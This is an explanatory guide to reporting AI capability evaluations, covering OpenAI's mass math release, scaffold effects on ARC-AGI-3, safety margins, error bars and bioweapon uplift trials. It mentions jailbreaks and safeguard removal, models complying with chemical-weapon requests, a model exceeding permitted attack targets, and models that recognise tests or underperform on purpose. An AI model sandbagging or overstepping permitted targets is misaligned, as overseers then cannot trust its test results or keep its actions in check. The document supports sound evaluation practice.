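On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had resolved "more than 100 long-standing open problems". The advisory group (AGMAI) asked mathematicians how companies should release such results, citing as an example an OpenAI announcement that gave no details, and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) then recommended that companies publish the model's name, the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost and how much of each proof a computer had checked. It also recommended that a company releasing many results at once explain how it chose the problems and state how many comparable ones its models had failed to solve.

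A week later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, with solutions to or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given the model. OpenAI had consulted the group, and the new claim was much easier to check than the September one.

The figure of 722 is the least informative, because it counts documents and several documents may concern one problem. Some documents also depend on others. For example, the model used results from two other papers in the release to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions.

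The figure of 372 problems combines full and partial solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 problems fully solved, 100 solved in special cases, and 37 with other kinds of progress. A full solution answers the question as mathematicians posed it, and the answer can be no. In 78 cases the model's result was a counterexample.

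Whether a result counts as a solution or as progress can depend on the wording of the problem. The best-known manuscript in the release concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. This was only progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, but it fully solved the problem of ruling out zeros in a strip of fixed width, which nobody had done before.

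The figure of 4,000 lets readers calculate a success rate. The model made at least some progress on about 9% of the problems and fully solved about 6%. This partly addresses Gary Marcus's complaint that OpenAI disclosed no failure rate. Readers still need to know how OpenAI chose the problems, because solving 6% of a list of famous problems would be a much greater achievement than solving 6% of a list of neglected ones. Leech and colleagues offer some evidence on this, finding that the results included 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI.

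OpenAI's statements about human help were less precise. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) said "almost all" did. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI noted separately that the zeta result didn't come from its standard procedure, but someone who read only the other statements might conclude that it also took one prompt and three hours. A word like "most" is especially likely to mislead when the exception is the result that gets the most attention. OpenAI also published the prompts for only ten of the results and identified the model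 only as an internal one.

Many of the manuscripts came with a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If a proof passes, its reasoning is correct, but readers still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem, because the computer checks only the Lean version. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of conjectures in Lean, invites contributors to fix "misformalisations" of this kind. Confirming the match can be quick. The Lean statement of the zeta result, for example, is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function. A checked proof doesn't show how much people helped, how original the idea is or how often the model failed on other problems.

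Published figures for the share of results with computer-checked proofs differ. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that a computer had checked 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. Leech and colleagues gave 42%, apparently of the 372 problems. The 162 may be a count of problems, not manuscripts, because 162 out of 372 is about 44%. If so, the two sources roughly agree, and the 22% comes from dividing by the wrong total.

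For the remaining results, readers have to rely on the written argument. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's notes to the collection, which warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Some did, and the company withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper.

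OpenAI handled the withdrawals well. It identified the papers, gave the reason, traced the error to the papers that depended on it and recorded the change in a public log. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had also counted 14 papers that needed repairs, which they considered normal for advanced mathematics. Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that is not a reliable estimate of the collection's error rate, since it includes only errors found on the first day. After a withdrawal, a company should also update any totals that included the withdrawn papers and date the new totals.

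### Rewriting a headline

Suppose the developer in the running example announces, "Our AI now rivals expert biologists in the lab." The table breaks this claim into parts and gives invented details for each.

| Part | Problem with the headline | Precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| System | "Our AI" could be any of the company's models | Model A, version of 3 March, without safeguards |
| Task | "In the lab" suggests physical work | Naming the likeliest cause of a failed biology experiment from a written description |
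| Conditions | None given | One attempt per question, no internet access |
| Success | "Rivals" has no marking rule | The answer names the cause that the original laboratory confirmed, and no other |
| Number of tasks | None given | 60 correct out of 100 |
| Comparison | "Expert biologists" could be anyone | Twelve biologists with PhDs, who worked alone without internet access and averaged 62 |
| Human help | None given | Staff wrote one prompt, used it for every question and gave no hints |

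The developer could then write: "Model A (version of 3 March, without safeguards) was given descriptions of 100 failed biology experiments and named only the confirmed cause in 60 of them. It had one attempt at each, no internet access and no hints, and we used the same prompt throughout. Twelve biologists with PhDs, working alone under the same conditions, averaged 62."

A newspaper headline could shorten that to "AI model comes close to biologists on a written troubleshooting test" and still be accurate. The developer can also say what would falsify the claim, for example by committing to withdraw the comparison if the model scores below 50 when an outside team tests the same version with the same prompt. If the developer believes the model would be just as useful to someone at a laboratory bench, it should claim that separately and test it by giving the model to people running real experiments.

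## Describing the system tested and the effort made to bring out its abilities

In the running example, the model scored 60 but would have scored 80 with better elicitation. The developer adds filters when a model scores 70, so whether this model gets them depends only on the test conditions.

### Seven conditions to record

| Condition | What to record | How readers go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
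| Model version | The exact version, and whether customers will get the same one | They overrate or underrate the released model, depending on which version the developer tested |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and how many requests the model refused | If they were on, readers underrate the model's ability. If they were off, readers overrate what an ordinary user can get from it |
| Scaffold and tools | Which scaffold the developer used, what the model could search or run, and how much it could remember | If the scaffold was basic, they underrate what a better-equipped user could do. If it was elaborate, they overrate the model on its own |
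| Prompts | The wording, and whether staff adjusted it using the test questions | A careless prompt makes the model look weaker, and one adjusted to the test questions makes it look stronger |
| Reasoning budget | How much the model could think before answering | At a low setting, they underrate its best performance. At the highest, they may overrate what customers will get |
| Attempts | How many the model had, and who or what picked the final answer | With one attempt, they underrate danger. With the best of many, they overrate dependability |
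| Time spent | The limit for each task, and how long staff worked on elicitation | If either was short, they underrate what a patient user could achieve |

Writing good prompts, connecting tools and reading through failed attempts takes work, and a team that skips this work usually gets a lower score. When a developer leaves the test conditions out of a safety report, readers are therefore more likely to underrate the danger than to overrate it. After reviewing reports on models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, AI Lab Watch judged that reported capabilities were "substantially—sometimes massively—weaker than their true capabilities". It added that it had cherry-picked its examples because companies had published too little for a systematic analysis.

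A score from one version of a model may be too low or too high for the version released. Developers often keep training a model while they test it, so an early version may score lower than the released one. McCaslin and colleagues also cite evidence that companies have tried several variants of a model on a benchmark and fitted them to it, which may make the score too high. An outside team also needs to know the exact version to repeat the test.

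### What the scaffold adds

Some of the largest recent differences in scores come from the scaffold. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a benchmark of simple puzzle games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed when they first played. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

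In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public set of games. This puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. The company found two causes in the benchmark's official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to make sense of the game again at each move. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation grew past 175,000 characters.

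OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the remedy, which was to keep the reasoning and compress old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Its overall score rose to 38.3% while it produced a sixth as much text, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

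Zeng and colleagues scored 95.35% on the public games with the same model. Their scaffold has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. They disclosed that part of the gain came from rerunning any game that scored below 80, this time at a higher reasoning setting, and keeping the better result. Still, a single model scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same games within about a month, without being retrained. Anyone who had seen only the 13% would have concluded that the model could hardly cope with an unfamiliar task.

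ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, now publishes results from two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. The scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the other scores come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

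| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is about 20 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon in the standard setup and 2.5 points ahead in the adapted one. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with about 80%, so a company could truthfully say that GPT-6.2 Astra beats or loses to Claude Fable 5.2, depending on which Astra score it quotes. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% score without naming the setup. A reader who put that beside a rival's standard score would be comparing two different tests.

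A safety report should rest on the best setup the developer can build or find, including scaffolds that tell the model how to approach a problem. Someone planning an attack can use a helpful scaffold too, and once its makers publish it, he doesn't have to write it himself. The developer can also give the standard score, as long as it labels both. Standard scores let buyers compare models under equal conditions, and they avoid giving a model all the credit for a solution when some of it belongs to the people who wrote the scaffold.

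Differences like these also appear when two companies report on the same model. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, notes that Anthropic reported a score of 75.4% for its Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while Meta reported 68.3%. On another test, AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3%. Self-interest can't easily explain the AutomationBench gap, because the rival published the higher score. Marie suspects differences in the benchmark version, scaffold, tools, budgets or scoring. A scaffold determines many details that can each change a score, such as whether the model may try again after an error and whether a server crash counts as a failure.

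### Prompts, reasoning and time

A model can be capable of answering a question and still be marked wrong. AI Lab Watch mentions models that gave up too early or put the answer in the wrong format, both of which a real user could fix. In the running example, suppose the developer reads the 40 wrong answers and finds that 12 named the right cause but exceeded the word limit. With one more line in the prompt, the model would have scored 72 and crossed the threshold. If a developer reports why its model failed as well as how often, readers can judge whether a better prompt would have helped.

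Adjusting the prompt can also inflate a score. If staff rewrite the prompt ten times and check each version against the same 100 questions, they will end up with wording that suits those questions. They can avoid this by trying out prompts on a separate set of questions and using the test questions only once.

How much a larger reasoning budget helps depends on the other test conditions. In ARC Prize's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 98% at every setting from medium up. Reporting results from only one setup would therefore mislead readers about how much reasoning effort matters. The standard run also cost less at the maximum setting, about $26,000 compared with $48,000 at medium, because the model finished the games in fewer moves. Developers should therefore check whether a lower setting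 reduces the total cost before choosing it to save money.

Time limits matter most for slow models. In OpenAI's launch announcement, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. With a one-hour limit, Sol would probably have run out of time on many tasks that it could finish. The resulting score might be fair for a customer who needs quick results, but it would understate what Sol could do for someone willing to wait.

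The time staff spend on elicitation is easy to forget because it doesn't appear in the test's settings. Holden Karnofsky imagines an attacker who has six months to get a model to help with a weapon. If the developer's staff spent three days looking for good prompts and tools, readers should know that when they decide how much weight to give a low score.

### One attempt or several

Suppose a model has a chance p of succeeding at a task on each of k independent attempts. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chance that every attempt succeeds is p^k.

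| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | Success in all 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.1 | About 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| p = 0.9 | All but certain | About 35% |

The chance of at least one success usually matters more when assessing danger, because an attacker who can recognize a success can ignore the failures. Dependability has more to do with the chance of succeeding every time. For example, a pharmacy that uses a model to check prescriptions needs every check to be right, and a model that is right 90% of the time has about a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten checks.

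However, the success rate for a single attempt is a better guide when a failure wastes months of laboratory work or alerts the police, because an attacker then gets few attempts. Some dangerous projects also need a long run of successes. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time will complete the whole project only 35% of the time. But if it can notice a failed step and retry it once, its success rate rises to 99% per step and about 90% for the whole project.

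Anthropic used to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. AI Lab Watch quotes its reasoning that a model that passes 10% of the time can probably be easily improved to pass far more often. The rule is much better than allowing one try, but a model with a 10% success rate would still fail all ten tries about 35% of the time. Testers would need 29 tries to bring that below 5%.

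These formulas work for a single task but can mislead when p is an average over a whole benchmark. Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 questions with one attempt at each. If it has a 10% chance on every question, it will solve about 65 with ten attempts at each. But if it always solves the same ten questions and never solves the others, it will still solve only ten. Putting the average into the first formula therefore gives the most that extra attempts could achieve, and putting it into the second gives the least consistency the model could have. To find the actual values, the developer has to run the repeated attempts, and it should publish how many succeeded on each question.

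Counting a question as solved if any of ten answers is right suits tasks where success is obvious, such as breaking into a computer, better than it suits troubleshooting. A developer with the answer key can see at once that the seventh of ten suggested causes is correct, but a user may have to test all ten in the laboratory.

Tests of AI research often grade the quality of a result, so they produce no simple success rate to put into the formulas. Extra attempts can still raise the score. If three attempts earn 0, 0.1 and 0.8, the average is 0.3 but the best is 0.8. Google DeepMind's two scores were about 0.15 at first and about 0.72 with several attempts. The higher score is more relevant to the danger that AI speeds up AI research, because a researcher can let a model try overnight and keep the best program. OpenAI and Anthropic counted only one attempt on such tasks, so a reader who compared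 their scores with DeepMind's new one would have overrated DeepMind's model.

Published evidence on dependability is scarcer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people would find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The same five averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. The p^k formula gives about 89% for four independent attempts at 97%, but it doesn't strictly apply here because one variant may be harder for a model than another.

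The choice of measure can hide how inconsistent the weaker models are. The least consistent model scored almost 99% when one success was enough, close to the 100% of the best five, but only 18.6% when it had to succeed every time. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the results probably understate how dependable these models are on ordinary simple tasks. The results still give firms a good reason not to assume that a model described as "97% correct" is safe to leave unattended.

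### With and without safeguards

For a dangerous ability, a developer should run the test once with the safeguards off and once with them on. Suppose the model in the running example scores 60 without safeguards. With them on, it refuses 30 of the 100 questions and gets 42 right. If the developer publishes only the 42, readers can't tell whether the model is weak or merely refuses a lot. The difference matters because if someone found a jailbreak, a way of asking that gets past the safeguards, the score would return to 60. Publishing only the 60 would tell readers what the model could do if misused, but not how hard it would be to misuse.

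Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, point out that people can also remove safeguards by training the model further, or avoid them by stealing a copy that never had them. The paper also gives a reason to test the safeguards of weak models: a weak model may be safe only because it is weak, so a developer that never checks its safeguards won't know whether they will work on a stronger successor.

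Their case study compared four models of the time. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% of the mild questions correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while the other three each complied with less than 15%.

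o1 and GPT-4o look equally worrying on knowledge alone, although GPT-4o was far easier to misuse. Judged only by compliance, o1 looks as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but anyone who stole o1 would have a much more knowledgeable model. Bowen and colleagues set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they call arbitrary. The study is more useful for showing why both tests are needed than for measuring how dangerous the four models were.

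They also found that companies' reporting practices differed. OpenAI's report on o1 gave results with and without safeguards, while Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave them only with safeguards. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't define the term or report how the models did with safeguards on. The missing definition matters because a low-refusal version that still declined 10 of 100 questions would score below its true ability. Developers can solve this by publishing the number of refusals in the runs with and without safeguards.

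When safeguards are on, test results also depend on elicitation. If testers ask for help with a weapon once, in plain words, and the model refuses, they have learned very little about what a determined user could get. The report should state who tried to get past the safeguards, what methods they used and how long they spent trying.

When a developer compares two models, it should also say whether the safeguards were on for both. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra described a test of whether models go beyond the targets they have permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Readers can't tell from the sentence reporting these results whether Astra also ran without safeguards. If it had them on, they might account for some of the improvement.

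### Weighing more effort against a safety margin

No test brings out everything a model can do, and thorough tests are expensive. ARC Prize's eight runs of GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and above cost about $226,000 for a single benchmark. A developer can save money by testing less thoroughly and leaving a safety margin by acting at a lower score than the one it considers worrying.

The margin has to be at least as large as the amount by which the quick test understates the model's ability. The developer in the running example could estimate that amount by running the thorough version on 20 randomly chosen questions. If the model gets 12 of them right in the quick version and 16 in the thorough one, the quick version understates its score by about 20 points, and a quick score of 50 should be treated like a thorough score of 70. Twenty questions give only a rough estimate, so the developer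 might add another 10 points to the margin and act at a quick score of 40.

A new model that scores 25 on the quick test then needs no further testing, but one that scores 45 needs either the thorough test or the filters. The developer pays for the thorough test only when a model's status is in doubt, and can avoid even that by adding filters the model may not need. A wide margin makes such false alarms more common, but it costs less than testing every model thoroughly.

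The estimate is the weak point because the gain from better elicitation varies widely. On ARC-AGI-3, keeping the model's reasoning and compressing old messages added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The adapted setup, which does much the same, added 37 for GPT-6 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. A margin based on GPT-5.6 Sol's gain would have been too small for the other two models. Zeng and colleagues' scaffold, with its reruns, added 82 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the retest of Meta's cyber evaluation produced an even larger gain. No developer would willingly adopt a margin wide enough to cover gains like those. A margin can make up for modest shortcuts, but the developer still has to give the model the obvious tools and a fair number of attempts.

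The improvement from one model to the next is a poor basis for setting the margin. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, at 0.24. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two teams was ten times the gap between the two models, so a margin based on the gap between models would have been far too narrow. Anthropic warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. AI Lab Watch assumed that Anthropic's scores were lower because its elicitation was weaker, but allowed that Anthropic might have had a good reason for its approach and asked it to explain.

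A margin must also allow for the improvements people make to prompts and scaffolds after a model's release, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can repeat the test and add filters. It can't add filters to copies that people have already downloaded, so the margin for a downloadable model should be wider from the start. Models may also recognize that they are being tested, or do worse than they could for other reasons, so a low score needs support from other evidence.

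The developer could write: "Our quick test understates this model's score by about 20 points. We allow a margin of 30, and we will run the thorough test again in six months, or sooner if a better scaffold appears." An outsider who thinks a 30-point margin is too small can then name a tool the developer didn't try, or run the test with that tool and publish the result.

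## Reporting the numbers: uncertainty, comparisons and selection

Even if the developer in the running example fully describes its test conditions, the score of 60 depends partly on luck. Another 100 troubleshooting questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score, and the report should show how much the score is likely to vary.

### Error bars

The *standard error* measures how much a score typically varies from one set of questions to the next. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 60 correct answers out of 100, that is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the score gives a *95% confidence interval*, a range that will include the model's long-run average on such questions about 95% of the time. Here the range is about 50 to 70. The developer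 adds filters at 70, so a score of 60 is not quite enough to establish whether the model is below the threshold.

Many safety tests are smaller than this. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025. One, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. A model that scored 70% on a test of that size would have a standard error of about 8 points, so the interval would run from about 54% to 86%. Narrowing it to 5 points either way would take about 320 questions.

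The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 33 questions, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the developer could be certain that the model will never succeed. But a model with a 9% chance of answering each question correctly would still fail all 33 about one time in 20. A developer that reports no successes should therefore give an upper limit on the success rate, which is 9% here and roughly 3 divided by the number of questions in general.

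The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the 100 troubleshooting questions consist of five questions about each of 20 experiments, and for each experiment the model gets either all five right or all five wrong. The developer then has only 20 independent results, so the standard error is 11 points, not 4.9. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a correction for related questions and applies it to real results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times as large as the uncorrected one, so the test's 9,622 questions were only about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

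Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. Developers have been slow to do this. Reed and colleagues compared reports from three companies that had all used versions of the same virology test, and only Google DeepMind's report gave labelled confidence intervals for that test.

Error bars cover only the random variation from choosing questions and sampling answers. They don't account for a careless prompt or a wrong answer key, so a weak test with thousands of questions can underestimate a model's ability and still have narrow error bars.

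### Comparing two models

When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, it reported a score of 86.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, against 86.4% for GPT-4. The test has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 0.29 points. The standard error of a difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), here about 0.41 points, so the 0.4-point gap is about one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. Chan likewise wrote in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that the gap "probably doesn't mean very much".

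Developers can compare two models more precisely when both have answered the same questions. Suppose Model A gets 60 of the 100 troubleshooting questions right and Model B gets 68. The totals alone give a standard error of 6.8 points for the difference, so the 8-point gap could easily be luck. A *paired comparison* also uses which questions each model got right. The table shows two ways the same totals could arise.

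| | Models mostly agree | Models often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 40 |
| Only A right | 2 | 20 |
| Only B right | 10 | 28 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 12 |
| Standard error of the difference | 3.4 points | 6.9 points |

If the models' results mostly match, B is correct on ten of the twelve questions where they differ, and the gap is more than two standard errors. If their results often differ, B is correct on 28 of 48, which is weak evidence that it is better. Miller calls pairing a "free" gain in precision because it requires no extra questions. But a developer that copies a rival's total from an announcement can't pair the results, because the total doesn't show which questions the rival's model got right. Developers could solve this by publishing results question by question, or at least giving them to other testers.

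### Human baselines and other comparison points

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six biology and chemistry tests only with those of other Gemini models. Readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors, but not whether any of them were good. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, comparing the model with experts gives a very different impression of its abilities than comparing it with earlier Gemini models.

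A human baseline needs its own error bars. In the running example, twelve biologists averaged 62. If their individual scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, the standard error of that average is about 3 points, so the model's 60 is statistically indistinguishable from the biologists' average. The average also hides the range of scores. A model that scores 60 might do better than five of the twelve biologists and far worse than the best one. Time limits also affect the baseline, since an expert with 20 minutes per question will usually do worse than the same expert with a day.

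The format of a test can hide progress between models. OpenAI's report on o3 gave results on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory problems. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one answer from a list, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct statement. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

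Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached *saturation*, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between models. This can happen at scores well below 100% if the remaining questions are ambiguous or depend on details that no model can supply. SecureBio's recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that models with equal scores on the easier format might still differ in ability, as it had done when it changed the format of ProtocolQA.

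### GPT-4 and the 50 comparisons

Test questions measure what a model knows, but misuse thresholds usually concern how much a model would help someone. An *uplift trial* measures this by giving some people access to a model and comparing their results with those of people without it. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reported such a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 access got a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

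Everyone answered five tasks that covered the stages of creating a biological threat. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of ten for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult people found it. Experts with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The differences in completeness were 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI reported that none of the differences were statistically significant and concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

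A result is usually called *statistically significant* if luck alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A researcher who makes many comparisons is therefore likely to find some significant results by luck. With 50 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is about 92% (1 − 0.95^50). The *Bonferroni correction* reduces this chance by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons.

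OpenAI compared the people with and without GPT-4 on five measures in each of five tasks, for two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. If OpenAI corrected for all 50, a difference would count as significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 0.1% of the time. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction.

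Chan objected that OpenAI was "really measuring only one thing", whether GPT-4 helped people complete the whole project. The five tasks are parts of that project, so he thought it made more sense to add the scores and test the total once. He described the correction as covering the five tasks, which would have set the significance threshold at 1%. OpenAI's appendix describes a correction across all measures, tasks and groups, so the threshold was probably stricter than Chan realized.

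Marcus made the same objection at greater length. He argued that the correction exists to stop researchers from trawling through data for anything that looks interesting, whereas OpenAI had an obvious question before it started. He also stressed that each arm of the trial had only 25 people and that failing to find a significant effect doesn't show that there is none. With arms that small and a threshold of 0.1%, an effect would have to be larger than the ordinary spread between individuals to have an 80% chance of reaching significance. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without the correction, the same data would have led readers to judge GPT-4 a potential aid to people who want to create biological threats.

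There are still good reasons to correct for multiple comparisons. OpenAI made dozens of them, and GPT-4 had no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty. Someone who picks out total accuracy after seeing the results is choosing the measure that differed between the groups. Marcus's own analysis shows how tempting this is. He noted that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 on one task, compared with one of the 25 without it, and described this as a fourfold increase in the chance of success. But if chance alone had decided which group those five experts were in, at least four of them would have been in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time, and there were ten such comparisons to choose from.

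He also argued that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if each task were a coin flip. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results weren't independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task.

Chan and Marcus are right about the main comparison. OpenAI could have named total accuracy as its primary measure before the trial, tested it once at the 5% significance level, and corrected the tests of all other measures for multiple comparisons. It would then have reported a significant effect without being open to the accusation that it chose the measure afterwards. In a safety test, missing a real effect is usually worse than raising a false alarm, as OpenAI acknowledged in its discussion.

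The words "at most" were a separate mistake, because a non-significant result doesn't limit how large the effect might be. Readers need the upper end of the confidence interval to judge that, and in a small trial it can be far above the average.

### What later trials found

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) avoided the dispute over corrections by registering one primary outcome in advance. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to work through tasks that model the steps of producing a virus. Half had only the internet, and half also had leading AI models from mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the primary outcome, as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

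So few people finished that the trial gave little information about the primary outcome. The estimated ratio of success rates was 0.79, but the interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They labelled this analysis as unplanned. The pooled range supports a much better "at most" statement than OpenAI's because it gives readers an actual upper limit.

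One secondary result shows why it matters to correct for multiple comparisons. Among the people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of those without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2.5% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold. But this was one of four tasks, and dividing 5% by four gives a threshold of 1.25%, which the result misses. The people with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked, so some benefit is likely, though the steps aren't independent.

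AI made a much larger difference to work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with an expert baseline, novices with AI beat experts who had worked without it. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that covers both trials, suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

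Zhang and colleagues also used a less severe correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, in part of their analysis. It limits the expected share of flagged results that are false, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of flagging even one false result. Benjamini-Hochberg misses fewer real effects, so it is a reasonable choice when a developer is screening for many possible dangers and can follow up on the flagged results.

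These trials can't settle whether GPT-4's effect in OpenAI's study was real, because they used models about two years newer. They make it plausible, since OpenAI tested written answers and the later trials found a large effect on written work. A RAND Corporation trial of models from summer 2023 found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). But that trial involved only 15 teams and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

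Small trials are still common. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, describes a trial of whether its model Beam gave a novice more help than Kimi K3, an existing model from another developer. The report acknowledges that the trial lacked statistical significance and covered a single pathogen, and it discloses that Reflection excluded a participant for not finishing. Disclosing exclusions is good practice, because dropping people who give up can make either group look better than it was. Hong and colleagues instead counted people who dropped out as failures in their main analysis. Because Reflection compared Beam with another model, the trial would find no difference if both gave a novice a great deal of help.

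### Selective reporting in announcements

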